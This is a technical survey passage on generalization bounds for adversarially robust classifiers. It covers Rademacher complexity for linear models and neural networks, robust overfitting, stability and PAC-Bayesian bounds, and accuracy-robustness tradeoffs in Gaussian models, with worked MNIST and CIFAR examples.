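*Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (Awasthi, Frank and Mohri, 2020) gives a short proof of the lower bound. Reversing all the coins leaves the average over tosses unchanged, and replacing w by −w leaves the class unchanged. Doing both turns ⟨w,u⟩ − εv‖w‖₁ into ⟨w,u⟩ + εv‖w‖₁, so the two expressions have the same expected maximum. Their average is ⟨w,u⟩, and the average of two maxima is at least the maximum of the average, so R̃ is at least R_S(F). Cancelling ⟨w,u⟩ instead, in the same way, leaves the adversary's term and gives c = 1/(2√2), about 0.35. The larger of two numbers is at least half their sum, so the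 upper and lower bounds agree up to a constant factor.

For MNIST-sized images with d = 784, ε = 0.1, n = 1000 and W = 1, the extra term in the upper bound depends heavily on the norm:

| Constraint on the weights | d^(1/q) | Extra term |
|---|---|---|
| ‖w‖₁ ≤ 1 | 1 | 0.003 |
| ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1 | 28 | 0.089 |
| ‖w‖∞ ≤ 1 | 784 | 2.5 |

Awasthi and colleagues halve these values, because v is negative only half the time.

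### How the sample enters, and what the theorem assumes

The extra term depends on the sample only through its size. The training inputs enter through the standard complexity, which one can compute without their labels. For p = 2, this complexity is at most W/√n times the length of the longest input. For p = 1, Awasthi and colleagues give a bound that depends on the pixel with the largest root mean square across the sample, so a pixel that is bright in only a few images contributes little. With 784 pixels, 1000 images and no root mean square above 0.5, this bound is about 0.06. The more familiar bound, which uses the brightest single pixel, is 0.12 if that pixel has brightness 1.

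Yin and colleagues stress that the adversarial complexity depends explicitly on the dimension when p > 1, while the standard complexity does not. The standard complexity may still depend on the dimension through the inputs. If every pixel is +1 or −1, an image has Euclidean length 28, and the standard complexity for p = 2 is about 0.89. The adversary adds 0.089, or a tenth, and this proportion is the same in any dimension. In *Bridging the Gap*, Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2024) write the bound for ℓ∞ attacks and p = 2 as being of order (B + ε√d)W/√n, where B is the magnitude of the inputs and B + ε√d is the magnitude of the perturbed inputs. The dimension dominates this bound only if B does not also grow with it.

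The theorem holds for a distribution of any shape, but it assumes linear scores, a loss with bounded values and bounded slope, and examples drawn independently from one distribution. It also assumes a limit W on the weights that does not depend on the training data. If W is instead taken from the trained classifier, the bound needs a small extra term, because many classes have in effect been considered. Inputs can be unbounded, although a few with very large norms can make the standard complexity too large to be useful.

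### Which norm to constrain

The three classes with W = 1 in the table above are very different in size, which partly explains why the extra term is so small for the ℓ1 class. The earlier example of 784 weights of 1/28 has ℓ2 norm 1 but ℓ1 norm 28, so an ℓ1 class contains it only if W is at least 28. The extra term is then 28 × 0.0032, or 0.089, the same as for the ℓ2 class. The ℓ1 constraint gives a smaller extra term for classifiers that use fewer pixels. With 49 equal weights and ℓ2 norm 1, the ℓ1 norm is 7 and the extra term is 0.022. A classifier that uses a single pixel has norm 1 in both cases, so its extra term is 0.0032.

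Khim and Loh (2018), in *Adversarial risk bounds via function transformation*, avoid this difficulty by using two constraints. They assume ‖w‖₂ ≤ M₂, inputs of length at most R, and a separate limit M on the dual norm of the weights. Their bound on the adversarial complexity is

M₂R/√n + εM/(2√n)

The dimension does not appear in the bound, but for ℓ∞ attacks M is a limit on ‖w‖₁ and can be as large as √d·M₂. Khim and Loh worked independently of Yin and colleagues and did not prove a lower bound. They also bound the training loss under attack, which for the hinge loss exceeds the ordinary training loss by at most ε‖w‖∗ times the fraction of examples whose worst-case score is below 1.

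Awasthi and colleagues extended the theorem to attacks in any ℓ_r norm. The extra term is then at most

(εW/(2√n)) × max(d^(1 − 1/r − 1/p), 1)

with a lower bound that is smaller only by a factor of √2. The dimension drops out when 1/r + 1/p ≥ 1. Under an ℓ2 attack, an ℓ2 constraint is enough, and the extra term in the example is 0.0016. Under an ℓ∞ attack, only p = 1 works. From this they conclude that one should constrain the weights in the dual norm of the perturbation, or in an ℓp norm with a smaller p.

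This advice treats W as fixed. Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024) found this too simple in *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*. They assume that some linear classifier with weights w* labels every example robustly, and let the norm of w* determine W. The better constraint then depends on how many entries of w* and of the inputs are non-zero. The table gives their bounds for ℓ∞ attacks when d = 784 and every non-zero entry has size 1, omitting a common factor that shrinks like 1/√n.

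| Non-zero weights | Non-zero inputs | ℓ1 constraint | ℓ2 constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784 | 784 | 3,007 + 784ε | 784 + 784ε |
| 16 | 784 | 61 + 16ε | 112 + 112ε |
| 784 | 16 | 3,007 + 784ε | 112 + 784ε |
| 16 | 16 | 61 + 16ε | 16 + 112ε |

If the best classifier uses few pixels and the images are dense, ℓ1 gives the smaller bound with or without an adversary. If the best classifier uses every pixel, ℓ2 does. The adversary changes which bound is smaller only in the last row, at radii above about 0.47.

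Comparing upper bounds is a weak way to choose a penalty, since either bound may be loose. *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* (2024) compares the actual robust errors for Gaussian inputs, with each penalty's strength tuned. Under ℓ∞ attack, ℓ1 regularization did better than ℓ2 when the radius was large and data were scarce. As the radius grew, the best exponent moved smoothly from 2 to 1, so neither ℓ1 nor ℓ2 was best at intermediate radii. The dual norm is therefore a sensible default against strong attacks, but the Rademacher bounds do not show that it is best in general.

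### Experiments on MNIST

Yin and colleagues tested two predictions with linear classifiers for the ten MNIST digits. They trained on only 1,000 randomly chosen images so that the generalization gap would be large enough to measure.

The first experiment added a penalty λ‖w‖₁ to the adversarial training loss and varied λ and ε, with a fresh training sample for each of 10 runs. The robust generalization gap shrank as λ increased. This agrees with the theorem, but a strong enough penalty shrinks the gap of almost any model because it eventually forces all the weights to zero. Comparing ℓ1 and ℓ2 penalties at equal robust test error would have been more informative.

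The second experiment had no penalty and varied the dimension. Yin and colleagues used the original 784-pixel images and made two other versions. For the 196-pixel version, they replaced each 2 × 2 patch with one pixel whose value is the square root of the patch's sum of squares. For the 3,136-pixel version, they replaced each pixel of value a with four pixels of value a/2. All three versions of an image have the same ℓ2 length. From the smallest version to the largest, the factor √d in the bound is 14, 28 and 56, so with an ℓ2 constraint the extra term doubles at each step. The measured gap also grew with the dimension.

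This result depends less on dimension than it seems to. In the enlarged images every pixel is half as bright, while the adversary may still change it by ε. Four weights of w/2 give the same score as a weight w on an original pixel, but the adversary can now reduce the margin by 2ε|w| instead of ε|w|. Unequal weights within a patch cannot make this reduction smaller, because the score depends only on their sum. Adversarial training on the enlarged images at radius ε is therefore the same problem as training on the originals at radius 2ε. Copying each pixel four times at full brightness would have made no difference, because four weights of w/4 would give the same score and the same reduction in margin as the original weight. Similarly, ε and d enter the theorem's extra term only through the product ε·d^(1/q).

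The experiments test the direction of the effect but not its size. Yin and colleagues also proved a bound for K classes, with an extra term of (2WK/γ) × ε√K·d^(1/q)/√n. With ten classes, W = γ = 1 and p = 2, this term equals 5.6 for the original images, but the generalization gap cannot exceed 1.

### Does higher complexity make robust learning harder?

Yin and colleagues regard their lower bound as theoretical evidence that robust generalization can be hard. Khim and Loh had nearly the same upper bound and concluded that perturbations have "somewhat limited effects" on generalization. A later paper, *Robust optimization for adversarial learning with finite sample complexity guarantees* (2024), derives sample sizes with and without an adversary that differ only by constants. Upper bounds cannot settle whether perturbations make generalization harder, since the true generalization gap may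 be far below them. Yin and colleagues' lower bound does not settle it either, because it applies to the Rademacher complexity, which can rise when the gap does not.

The simplest case is a loss equal to the negative score, −y⟨w,x⟩, on bounded inputs, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The adversary raises this loss by the same multiple of ε‖w‖₁ on every example, so the increase cancels when the average loss on the training sample is subtracted from the average on fresh data. Each classifier therefore has the same generalization gap with and without the adversary, for every distribution. The Rademacher complexity can still be many times larger with the adversary, because ε‖w‖₁ acts like a constant function. Constants have no generalization gap, but they match random signs to some extent by chance, as in the two-point example.

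This seems to conflict with a known result, cited by Yin and colleagues, that complexity and the largest gap in the class are of the same order. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) notes that the lower bound in that result is slightly more complicated. In one standard version, the largest gap is at least half the complexity, minus a correction equal to the largest average value of any function in the class divided by 2√n. For worst-case scores, this correction is always larger than what the adversary adds.

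With a nonlinear loss, the shift does matter because it moves examples to a steeper or flatter part of the loss, which can increase or decrease the robust generalization gap. For example, if the radius is at least as large as the largest pixel value, no linear classifier of the form ⟨w,x⟩ can have a positive worst-case score. Under the ramp loss, every such classifier then has a loss of 1 on every example, so the gap is zero, even though the lower bound on the complexity of the scores keeps growing with ε. Robust learning is impossible in this case, but the failure already appears in the training loss, so a bound on the gap is not suitable for detecting it.

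Even a valid lower bound on the largest gap would describe only the worst classifier in the class, which may not be the one that training selects. Tsilivis and colleagues prove that, on data that a linear classifier can separate robustly, gradient descent in the limit of very small steps approaches the robust separator with the smallest ℓ2 norm. Coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time, approaches the one with the smallest ℓ1 norm. In simulations with dense weights and dense inputs, the two methods generalized about equally well without an adversary. Under ℓ∞ attack with few training examples, the robust generalization gap was more than 20 percentage points smaller for coordinate descent. The bounds in the table above did not predict this advantage. The difference disappears at the largest radius for which the training data remain separable, because both methods then arrive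 at the same classifier.

The bound can be compared with a known risk in the million-dimensional Gaussian example of the previous section, where the sample mean of 100 examples has an adversarial risk of 1%. Scaled to length 1, the sample mean has an average worst-case score of about 46 on fresh data. Each input has a length of about 20,000, so the class ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1 has a standard complexity of about 2,000 on such a sample, and the adversary adds at most 50. With γ = 46, the bound on the risk is nearly 90, although a risk cannot exceed 1. The adversary accounts for less than 3% of the bound, but it raises the number of samples needed for a risk of about 1% from one to about 100.

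## Extending the bounds to neural networks, 2018 to 2026

The symmetrization bound holds for any class of losses, so it covers neural networks as well as linear classifiers. Using it requires an upper bound on the adversarial Rademacher complexity of the network class. The two 2018 papers that introduced this quantity, by Khim and Loh and by Yin and colleagues, left open how to bound it for deep networks. In *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks*, Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2026) review the attempts since then and give their own solution.

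### Why the linear proof does not carry over

Without an adversary, the usual method is to remove one layer at a time. A network with l layers multiplies the input by a weight matrix, applies a simple function such as max(t, 0) to each coordinate (a ReLU unit), multiplies by the next matrix, and so on. Let M_j be a limit on the Frobenius norm of the j-th matrix, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For ReLU networks,

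complexity with l layers ≤ 2M_l × complexity with l − 1 layers

Repeating this step until only a linear layer remains gives a bound of order 2^l·B·M₁⋯M_l/√n for inputs of length at most B. A later refinement replaces 2^l with √l.

Each step compares two networks on the same n inputs. With an adversary, the left side uses the perturbations that are worst for the whole network, and the right side uses those that are worst for the network without its last layer, which are generally different. For example, suppose the adversary may move a single input x = 0 anywhere between −1 and 1, and the network has two hidden units, max(x, 0) and max(−x, 0). With output weights 1 and −1, the score is x, so the worst point for a positive example is −1. With output weights −1 and 1, the score is −x, so the worst point is +1. The hidden layer is the same in both cases, so it does not determine by itself which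 input it will receive.

The worst input perturbation for a linear classifier also depends on the weights, but the dual-norm formula reduces its effect to the term ε‖w‖₁. Networks with hidden layers have no such formula in general.

### Surrogate losses

Both 2018 papers avoided the difficulty by replacing the worst-case loss with a larger loss that is easier to handle. Yin and colleagues did this for ReLU networks with one hidden layer under ℓ∞ attack. An attack can raise a score by no more than the maximum of a quadratic expression whose unknowns lie between −1 and 1. Some unknowns describe the direction of the perturbation, and the others describe which hidden units are active. Finding this maximum is hard in general, but Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang had proposed a semidefinite relaxation for such networks. It replaces each product of two unknowns with an entry of a matrix that need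 only be positive semidefinite and have no diagonal entry above 1. The relaxed problem is solvable in polynomial time, and its maximum is never below the original one.

The resulting theorem bounds the adversarial risk by the fraction of training examples with a relaxed margin of at most γ, plus a complexity term. The adversary adds 2εb₁b₂/(γ√n) to that term, where b₁ limits the sum of the absolute first-layer weights and b₂ limits the size of the second layer. The input dimension appears only inside a logarithm, although b₁ may be large when there are many pixels. In an experiment on the whole MNIST training set, a stronger ℓ1 penalty reduced the robust generalization gap of a four-layer network. This is consistent with the theorem's use of ℓ1 norms, but the theorem does not cover networks that deep.

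Khim and Loh's surrogate, the tree transform, works at any depth. It moves the maximization inside the network, so that every path from the input to the output has its own worst perturbation. Consider a network that adds the hidden units max(1 + x, 0) and max(1 − x, 0). Its score is 2 for every x between −1 and 1, so an adversary who can move x by at most 1 from 0 cannot change the score. The tree transform uses x = −1 for the first unit and x = 1 for the second, which gives a score of 0. Mustafa, Lei and Kloft state in *On the Generalization Analysis of Adversarial Learning* (2022) that this kind of looseness can grow exponentially with depth.

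Both surrogates give valid upper bounds on adversarial risk, but neither bounds the robust generalization gap, because the training term in each bound is the surrogate loss. A network may withstand every allowed attack on its training images and still have a surrogate training loss close to 1. In 2021, Gao and Wang instead used the loss under a one-step attack. Such an attack can miss the worst point, so their result does not even bound adversarial risk. Xiao and colleagues also object to its assumption that the gradient of the loss has length at least κ at every input, because the bound tends to infinity as κ approaches zero.

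### Covering numbers and the true worst-case loss

In 2020 Awasthi and colleagues bounded the complexity of the true worst-case loss for networks with one hidden layer and two classes. With h hidden units, their bound is of order (B + ε)√(hd·log n)·M₁M₂/√n.

Xiao and colleagues extended this to networks of any depth in work first circulated in 2022. They use a covering number, the smallest number of functions such that every function in the class is within a chosen distance of one of them on the sample. A class with small covering numbers has a small Rademacher complexity. They then have to show that two networks with similar weights have similar worst-case losses, even though the adversary attacks them at different points.

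Let h₁ and h₂ be the losses of the two networks on one example, as functions of the perturbed input, and let a₁ and a₂ be their worst points. Suppose h₁(a₁) is the larger of the two worst-case losses. Because a₂ is the worst point for h₂, h₂(a₂) is at least h₂(a₁), and so

h₁(a₁) − h₂(a₂) ≤ h₁(a₁) − h₂(a₁)

The right side compares the two networks at the same input, which Xiao and colleagues call an intermediate adversarial example. The proof uses only the fact that this input lies in the perturbation set and therefore has length at most B + ε, so it needs no formula for the input.

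The usual next step, covering the outputs of each layer in turn, still fails because those outputs depend on the attacked point and hence on the later layers. Xiao and colleagues cover the weight matrices instead. A small change in each matrix changes the final score only slightly for every input of length at most B + ε. The price is a dependence on the number of weights. A matrix with h rows and h columns has h² free entries, so the logarithm of its covering number grows like h², and the square root of this logarithm enters the bound. For ℓ₂ attacks on ReLU networks of width at most h, with a loss of slope at most 1, the result is

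adversarial Rademacher complexity ≤ constant × (B + ε)·h·√(l log l)·M₁⋯M_l / √n

Under ℓ∞ attacks, the bound has an extra factor of √d, and B is the largest pixel value. The theorem holds for every data distribution, but it assumes limits on the weight norms and the size of the inputs.

The refined bound for standard training has no factor h, and it is not clear that the bound for adversarial training needs one. Xiao and colleagues' lower bound, of order (B + ε)M₁⋯M_l/√n, does not include width or depth as a factor. Its proof uses layers without non-linearity, so the network is a linear classifier. For ℓ∞ attacks, Yin and colleagues had already proved a lower bound for networks that includes the term ε√(d/n), so the dependence on input dimension is unavoidable under the norm limits they consider.

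*Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) reports a bound on the difference between adversarial and standard complexity that does not depend on width, depth or input size. It depends on how much the loss can rise when an input moves by ε, divided by √n. Limiting that rise is not enough for every class of losses, so a bound of this form needs some further restriction on the class. Suppose that for each subset of the training points the class contains a loss that is zero at all training points, rises to ε at distance ε from the points in the subset, and stays at zero around the others. The standard complexity is then 0, but the adversarial complexity is ε/2 for any sample size.

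Mustafa and colleagues also extended the bounds to deep networks in 2022, using a different method, and both groups describe their result as the first of its kind. They assume that the loss changes by at most a fixed amount per unit of perturbation, so a finite grid of perturbations can approximate the whole perturbation set to any desired accuracy. Applying every grid perturbation to every training example produces a much larger sample, and an ordinary covering bound for this sample controls the worst-case loss.

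In d dimensions the grid has exponentially many points, but the ordinary bounds depend only on the logarithm of the sample size, so after a square root the cost is a factor √d. For ℓ∞ attacks a second √d comes from measuring the inputs in the ℓ₂ norm. The linear theorem shows that one of these factors is unnecessary for linear classifiers, as Mustafa and colleagues acknowledge. The method's advantage is that it also covers attacks other than adding bounded noise. Four numbers describe a rotation or shear of an image, for instance, so the grid is small and the number of pixels enters only through logarithms. The number of classes and the network width also appear only inside logarithms, although the ratios of Frobenius to spectral norms in the bound can grow with width. (The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector.)

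When the loss is smooth and the adversarial training loss is zero, Mustafa and colleagues prove a faster rate, roughly 1/n instead of 1/√n. The faster bound contains the square of the norm product, so it improves on the slower bound only where the slower bound is already below 1.

### The size of the bounds for trained networks

The explicit constants in Xiao and colleagues' theorem show how much data a useful guarantee would need. Let N be the number of weights. With two classes, ℓ₂ attacks and the ramp loss with margin γ, the bound on adversarial risk adds the following to the training loss:

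48·√(N log(3l)/n) × (B + ε)M₁⋯M_l/γ

No training input can score above B·M₁⋯M_l, so the second factor is at least 1 if any example reaches the margin γ. A larger γ does not help, because the ramp loss on the training sample then rises by more than the complexity term falls. The bound can be below 1 only if n exceeds 48²·log(3l)·N, which is more than 4,100 training examples per weight even with a single hidden layer. The 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 are enough for a network with twelve weights, but even a linear classifier on these images has 3,072. The bound is therefore above 1 for every image network in practical use.

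Xiao and colleagues measured the norms in 88 trained VGG networks, a family of convolutional image classifiers, on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. Their bounds exceeded 10⁹. The adversary in these experiments could change each pixel by 8/255, and the largest network, VGG-19, gave these errors on CIFAR-10:

| Training method | Images | Training error | Test error | Gap (percentage points) |
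|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | unperturbed | 0% | 10.45% | 10.45 |
| Standard | perturbed | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Adversarial | unperturbed | 0% | 26.34% | 26.34 |
| Adversarial | perturbed | 0.02% | 58.92% | 58.90 |

Xiao and colleagues argue that their bound, though far too large, still ranks networks correctly. Adversarially trained networks had a larger product of weight norms relative to their margins, and also larger gaps on unperturbed images. This is some evidence that norms matter, but the two training methods differ in many other ways.

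The bound accounts less well for the difference between the last two rows, which describe the same network with the same weights. The robust gap is 2.2 times the standard gap, but neither of the main differences between the adversarial and standard bounds is close to that factor. The perturbation radius enters the bound only through B + ε, which is about 3% larger than B when pixels range from 0 to 1. The rest of the difference is mostly the factor h, which comes from covering the weight matrices and would be in the hundreds for a wide network.

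Weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, is a more direct test. As Xiao and colleagues increased it, both the norm product and the robust gap fell over a range of settings. At a setting of 0.009, the network learned nothing and had 90% error on both training and test images. The smallest norm product they got with adversarial training was about 6 × 10¹², still three times the value for standard training. As with the ℓ1 penalty on linear classifiers, a shrinking gap is weak evidence for the theorem when the training error also rises.

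### Robust overfitting and algorithmic stability

The gap also changes during a single training run. In robust overfitting, robust test error starts to rise late in training while robust training error keeps falling. Rice and colleagues reported this in 2020 for networks trained on CIFAR-10 against a 10-step attack. Soon after the first cut in the learning rate, the networks began to do worse against the same attack on test images. Tian and Mao (2025) saw the same pattern with a 3-step attack in *Algorithmic Stability Based Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Training*. In their run of 200 passes through the data, robust test error started to rise after the first learning-rate cut at pass 100.

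Algorithmic stability gives bounds that depend on how the network was trained, unlike bounds that cover all networks within given norm limits. If replacing one training example and retraining changes the expected loss on every possible example by at most ρ, then the expected generalization gap is also at most ρ.

Tian and Mao apply this idea to the attack as well as to the weights. They define the expansiveness of an attack as the distance that the perturbed input moves per unit of change in the weights, ignoring weight changes below a small threshold. If the loss and its gradient change at a limited rate with both inputs and weights, and the evaluation attack has bounded expansiveness, the robust gap after T updates is at most

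(constant/n) × Σ (2 + kq)^t, summed over t = 0, …, T

where q is the expansiveness of the training attack and k is a constant. The bound shrinks as n grows, but it grows exponentially with the length of training. Even for q = 0 the sum exceeds 50,000 after 15 updates, and each further update roughly doubles it. One pass through CIFAR-10 takes 50,000 updates in the procedure they analyse. The bound therefore cannot give a useful number for a real training run on a non-convex loss.

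Tian and Mao's bound is mainly useful for suggesting a cause of robust overfitting. In projected gradient descent, the sign of the gradient determines which way each pixel moves. When a gradient coordinate is close to zero, a tiny change in the weights can therefore reverse the pixel's direction. The expansiveness then has no finite limit as the threshold goes to zero. If the evaluation also uses this attack, the bound tends to a constant rather than to zero as the amount of data grows. This constant can be as large as 2ε√d times the steepest slope of the loss with respect to the input, and 2ε√d is about 3.5 for CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255.

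However, the loss need not jump when the perturbation does. For a linear classifier, the worst perturbation, −yε·sign(w), jumps when a weight changes sign, but the worst-case score, y⟨w,x⟩ − ε‖w‖₁, changes continuously. Any network's exact worst-case loss also changes continuously, by the comparison at an intermediate adversarial example. The constant in the bound therefore concerns an approximate attack, not adversarial risk itself. Tian and Mao acknowledge that the gap may vanish even though their bound does not, and that upper bounds may not adequately explain poor generalization.

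Tian and Mao replaced the sign with the smooth function tanh(γt), which approaches the sign as γ grows. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, smaller values of γ gave smaller generalization gaps. On CIFAR-10, robust overfitting appeared at γ = 100,000 but not at γ = 10. The smoother attack was also weaker, and networks trained against it often failed against the sign attack even on their training images. Since tanh(γt) is close to zero for small gradients, the smoother attack may simply have perturbed the images less. In a second set of experiments, they varied the shape of the region searched in each step while keeping its volume constant. Nearly all of these attacks led to gaps above 30 percentage points, including one that follows the gradient's direction without taking signs, so the sign step may contribute to robust overfitting but is not the only possible cause.

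### PAC-Bayesian bounds and the course of training

PAC-Bayesian bounds concern a probability distribution Q over weights instead of a single trained network. One chooses another distribution P before seeing the data. For losses between 0 and 1, the average worst-case loss under Q on fresh data exceeds its average on the sample by at most

(KL(Q‖P) + log(1/α))/β + β/(8n)

with probability at least 1 − α. Here KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far Q is from P, and β is a positive number chosen in advance. With the best β, the penalty for 50,000 images stays below 1 only if the divergence is below about 100,000.

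*How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?* (Xu and Zhang, 2024; final version July 2026) uses this bound to follow a network through training. Xu and Zhang criticize earlier bounds as loose and static, since these apply to a network at one moment. They model Q as a Gaussian whose centre and spread change during training, and treat the training loss as approximately quadratic near the current weights. One term of the resulting bound is half the sum, over directions in weight space, of the curvature of the loss times the variance of the weights. A direction with variance 0.01 and curvature 100 contributes 0.5. If a cut in the learning rate reduces the variance to 0.001, the contribution falls to 0.05, but it returns to 0.5 if the curvature later rises to 1,000.

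In Xu and Zhang's proposed explanation of robust overfitting, the weights fluctuate less along steep directions after the learning-rate cut, and robust accuracy jumps on both training and test data. They suggest that curvature then keeps increasing until it outweighs the smaller variance, and test accuracy declines. They support this explanation with estimates of curvature and gradient noise in each pass through the data. The explanation also fits the success of adversarial weight perturbation, a training method that penalizes sharp curvature and reduces the robust gap.

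The timing is plausible, but the curvature term comes from expanding the average training loss, which falls during robust overfitting. An increase in this term therefore does not by itself explain why the gap between test and training error grows. The theorem bounds that gap using the divergence, which can become very large when the variance of the weights shrinks. In a network with millions of weights, a tenfold fall in variance along 100,000 directions adds about 115,000 to the divergence through the logarithm of the variances, which is enough by itself to push the penalty for CIFAR-10 above 1.

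None of these theorems predicts VGG-19's 59-point gap, since all of them are compatible with both a gap of that size and a gap of zero. Their individual terms may still be useful as diagnostics, but the evidence for a general rule is poor. Xu and Zhang cite a 2023 study in which Kim and colleagues found that no single measure reliably indicates how well a network's robustness will generalize.

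## Accuracy against robustness with unlimited data

Even with enough data to close the robust generalization gap, the classifier with the lowest adversarial risk might make more errors on unperturbed inputs than the best ordinary classifier. *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training* (Mehrabi, Javanmard and colleagues, 2021) calls such a conflict fundamental if it remains with infinite data and unlimited computing power.

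Adversarially trained networks lose standard accuracy. *Adversarial robustness for latent models* (Javanmard and Mehrabi, 2021) gives 60% as the highest robust accuracy then known on CIFAR-10 without extra data, at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. The standard accuracy was 85%, about 10 percentage points below that of the best ordinary networks. We cannot tell from these figures whether the loss is fundamental, since it may also come from too little data or from the training method.

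### One strong feature and many weak ones

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a distribution in which accuracy and robustness necessarily conflict. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y with probability 0.95 and −y otherwise. Each of d weak features follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

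Let d = 10,000 and η = 0.03. A single weak feature has the same sign as the label 51% of the time, but the average of all 10,000 has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.87% of the time. An ℓ∞ adversary with ε = 0.06 can shift every weak feature by −0.06y, which changes the mean of the average to −0.03y. The strong feature is +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.06 cannot change its sign.

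| Classifier | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the weak features | 99.87% | 0.13% |
| Best combination without an adversary | 99.95% | 0.5% |
| Strong feature only | 95% | 95% |

Tsipras and colleagues prove that, on this distribution, any classifier with standard error δ has a robust accuracy of at most 19δ. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%.

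The proof compares two examples whose features have the same distribution, so no classifier can tell them apart. The first is an attacked example with label +1, a correct strong feature, and weak features that the adversary has shifted to mean −0.03. The second is an unattacked example with label −1, a wrong strong feature, and weak features that already have mean −0.03. A classifier that answers +1 is right on the first and wrong on the second. Since the strong feature is right 19 times as often as it is wrong, robust accuracy is at most 19 times the standard error.

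This argument applies to every classifier. It gives the same bound when the noise in the weak features is not Gaussian, provided that a shift of 2η turns the features of one class into those of the other. The strong feature must be imperfect, because a feature that always equalled the label would be both accurate and robust.

Tsipras and colleagues looked for the same pattern in linear classifiers for MNIST. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels weakly correlated with the label, while adversarial training gave none to pixels below a certain correlation. Ordinary training on only the well-correlated pixels also produced a robust classifier, and adding weaker pixels made it more accurate but less robust. These results fit the model, although the researchers note that noise in a finite sample can also produce brittle weights.

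### When Gaussian classes produce a conflict

Accuracy and robustness need not conflict when the data come from two Gaussian classes. If the classes are equally common, the noise is equal in all directions and the attack uses the ℓ₂ norm, the adversary only shortens the mean vector μ, so the most accurate classifier is also the most robust. Mehrabi and colleagues found the same result under ℓ₂ for an adversary who shifts the whole test distribution instead of single examples.

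Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020) show in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* that the best standard and robust classifiers no longer coincide when one class is rarer. Suppose μ has length 1, the noise has standard deviation 1, and only 20% of examples are positive. The best standard classifier answers +1 when the score ⟨μ,x⟩ exceeds ½ln(0.8/0.2), which is 0.69. With ε = 0.5, the adversary can halve the distance of the class means from the origin. A given score is then weaker evidence about the class, so the class frequencies should count for more, and the best robust threshold doubles to 1.39.

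| Threshold | Standard risk | Adversarial risk | Positive examples missed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | 11.2% | 20.8% | 38% |
| 1.39 | 13.7% | 18.6% | 65% |
| none (always answer −1) | 20% | 20% | 100% |

The most accurate classifier does worse under attack than one that ignores its input. Robustness also reduces accuracy mainly on the rare class, since the more robust classifier misses nearly two thirds of the positive examples even without an attack.

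Dobriban and colleagues prove that no other classifier improves on these thresholds. Their proof uses Gaussian isoperimetry, the fact that among all regions with a given probability under a normal distribution, a half-space gains the least probability when one adds every point within distance ε of it. So for any classifier, some threshold on ⟨μ,x⟩ does at least as well in both standard and adversarial risk. Varying the threshold gives every optimal tradeoff between the two risks.

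Equal class sizes prevent the conflict only when there are two classes. With three equally common classes centred at −1, 0 and 1 on a line, unit noise and ε = 0.3, the most accurate classifier has thresholds at −½ and ½. Its standard risk is 41.1% and its adversarial risk is 56.1%. A classifier that never predicts the middle class has a standard risk of 43.9% but an adversarial risk of only 49.5%. Attacks can push points from the middle class across either threshold, so giving up that class altogether can reduce the total adversarial risk. The most robust thresholds can therefore jump when the class proportions change slightly.

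Under ℓ∞ attack, accuracy and robustness usually conflict when the two classes are of equal size. For independent noise of equal size in every feature, *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* proves that the most accurate classifier is also the most robust only if all the non-zero coordinates of μ have the same magnitude, and that magnitude is at least ε. Real data are very unlikely to satisfy this condition. But choosing the most robust classifier loses little accuracy at small radii, where the loss grows at most like ε². With five features of mean 0.6 and five of mean 0.3, for example, the best standard risk is 6.7%. The most robust classifier's standard risk is 0.07 percentage points higher at a radius of 0.1 and about 0.5 points higher at 0.2.

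The loss of accuracy can be much larger when there are many weak features. If the strong feature in the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues is replaced with a Gaussian one of mean 1.645y, it still predicts the label correctly 95% of the time, and the data become an ordinary mixture of two Gaussians. At ε = 0.06, the most robust classifier gives no weight to the 10,000 weak features, and its standard risk is 5%, compared with 0.03% for the most accurate classifier. The conflict between accuracy and robustness in a Gaussian mixture can therefore be absent, negligible or large, so we cannot predict from the model alone what will happen with photographs.

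### Low-dimensional data

Images occupy a small part of the space of possible pixel values. Javanmard and Mehrabi cite estimates that MNIST images, which have 784 pixel values, vary locally in about 14 directions, and that CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072, vary locally in about 35. They study data of the form x = Wz, where the d × k matrix W maps k hidden features z to d pixel values. The hidden features follow a two-class Gaussian mixture with unit noise. They also allow an increasing function to act on each pixel value after this mapping.

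Their analysis concerns the boundary risk, which is a classifier's adversarial risk minus its standard risk. It equals the probability that the classifier is right about an input but an allowed perturbation can change its answer. If the most accurate classifier has a boundary risk near zero, its adversarial risk is close to the lowest possible, because no classifier's adversarial risk can be below the lowest standard risk.

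Suppose the rows of W have length 1 and W stretches every hidden direction equally. Each unit of hidden distance then becomes √(d/k) units in pixel space, so an ℓ₂ perturbation of length ε moves the hidden features by at most ε√(k/d). With a hidden mean of length 2 and ε = 1, the standard risk is 2.3% for every k. The adversarial risk of the best standard classifier is 15.9% when k = d = 784 but 3.1% when k = 14.

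The improvement depends as much on how W scales the data as on the data's dimension. Between these two cases, the distance between the class means in pixel space grows from 4 to about 30 while the adversary's budget stays the same. The theorem's condition is also stricter for ℓ∞ attacks, which can have an ℓ₂ length of up to ε√d. In the same example, it requires ε√k to tend to zero, so extra pixels no longer help.

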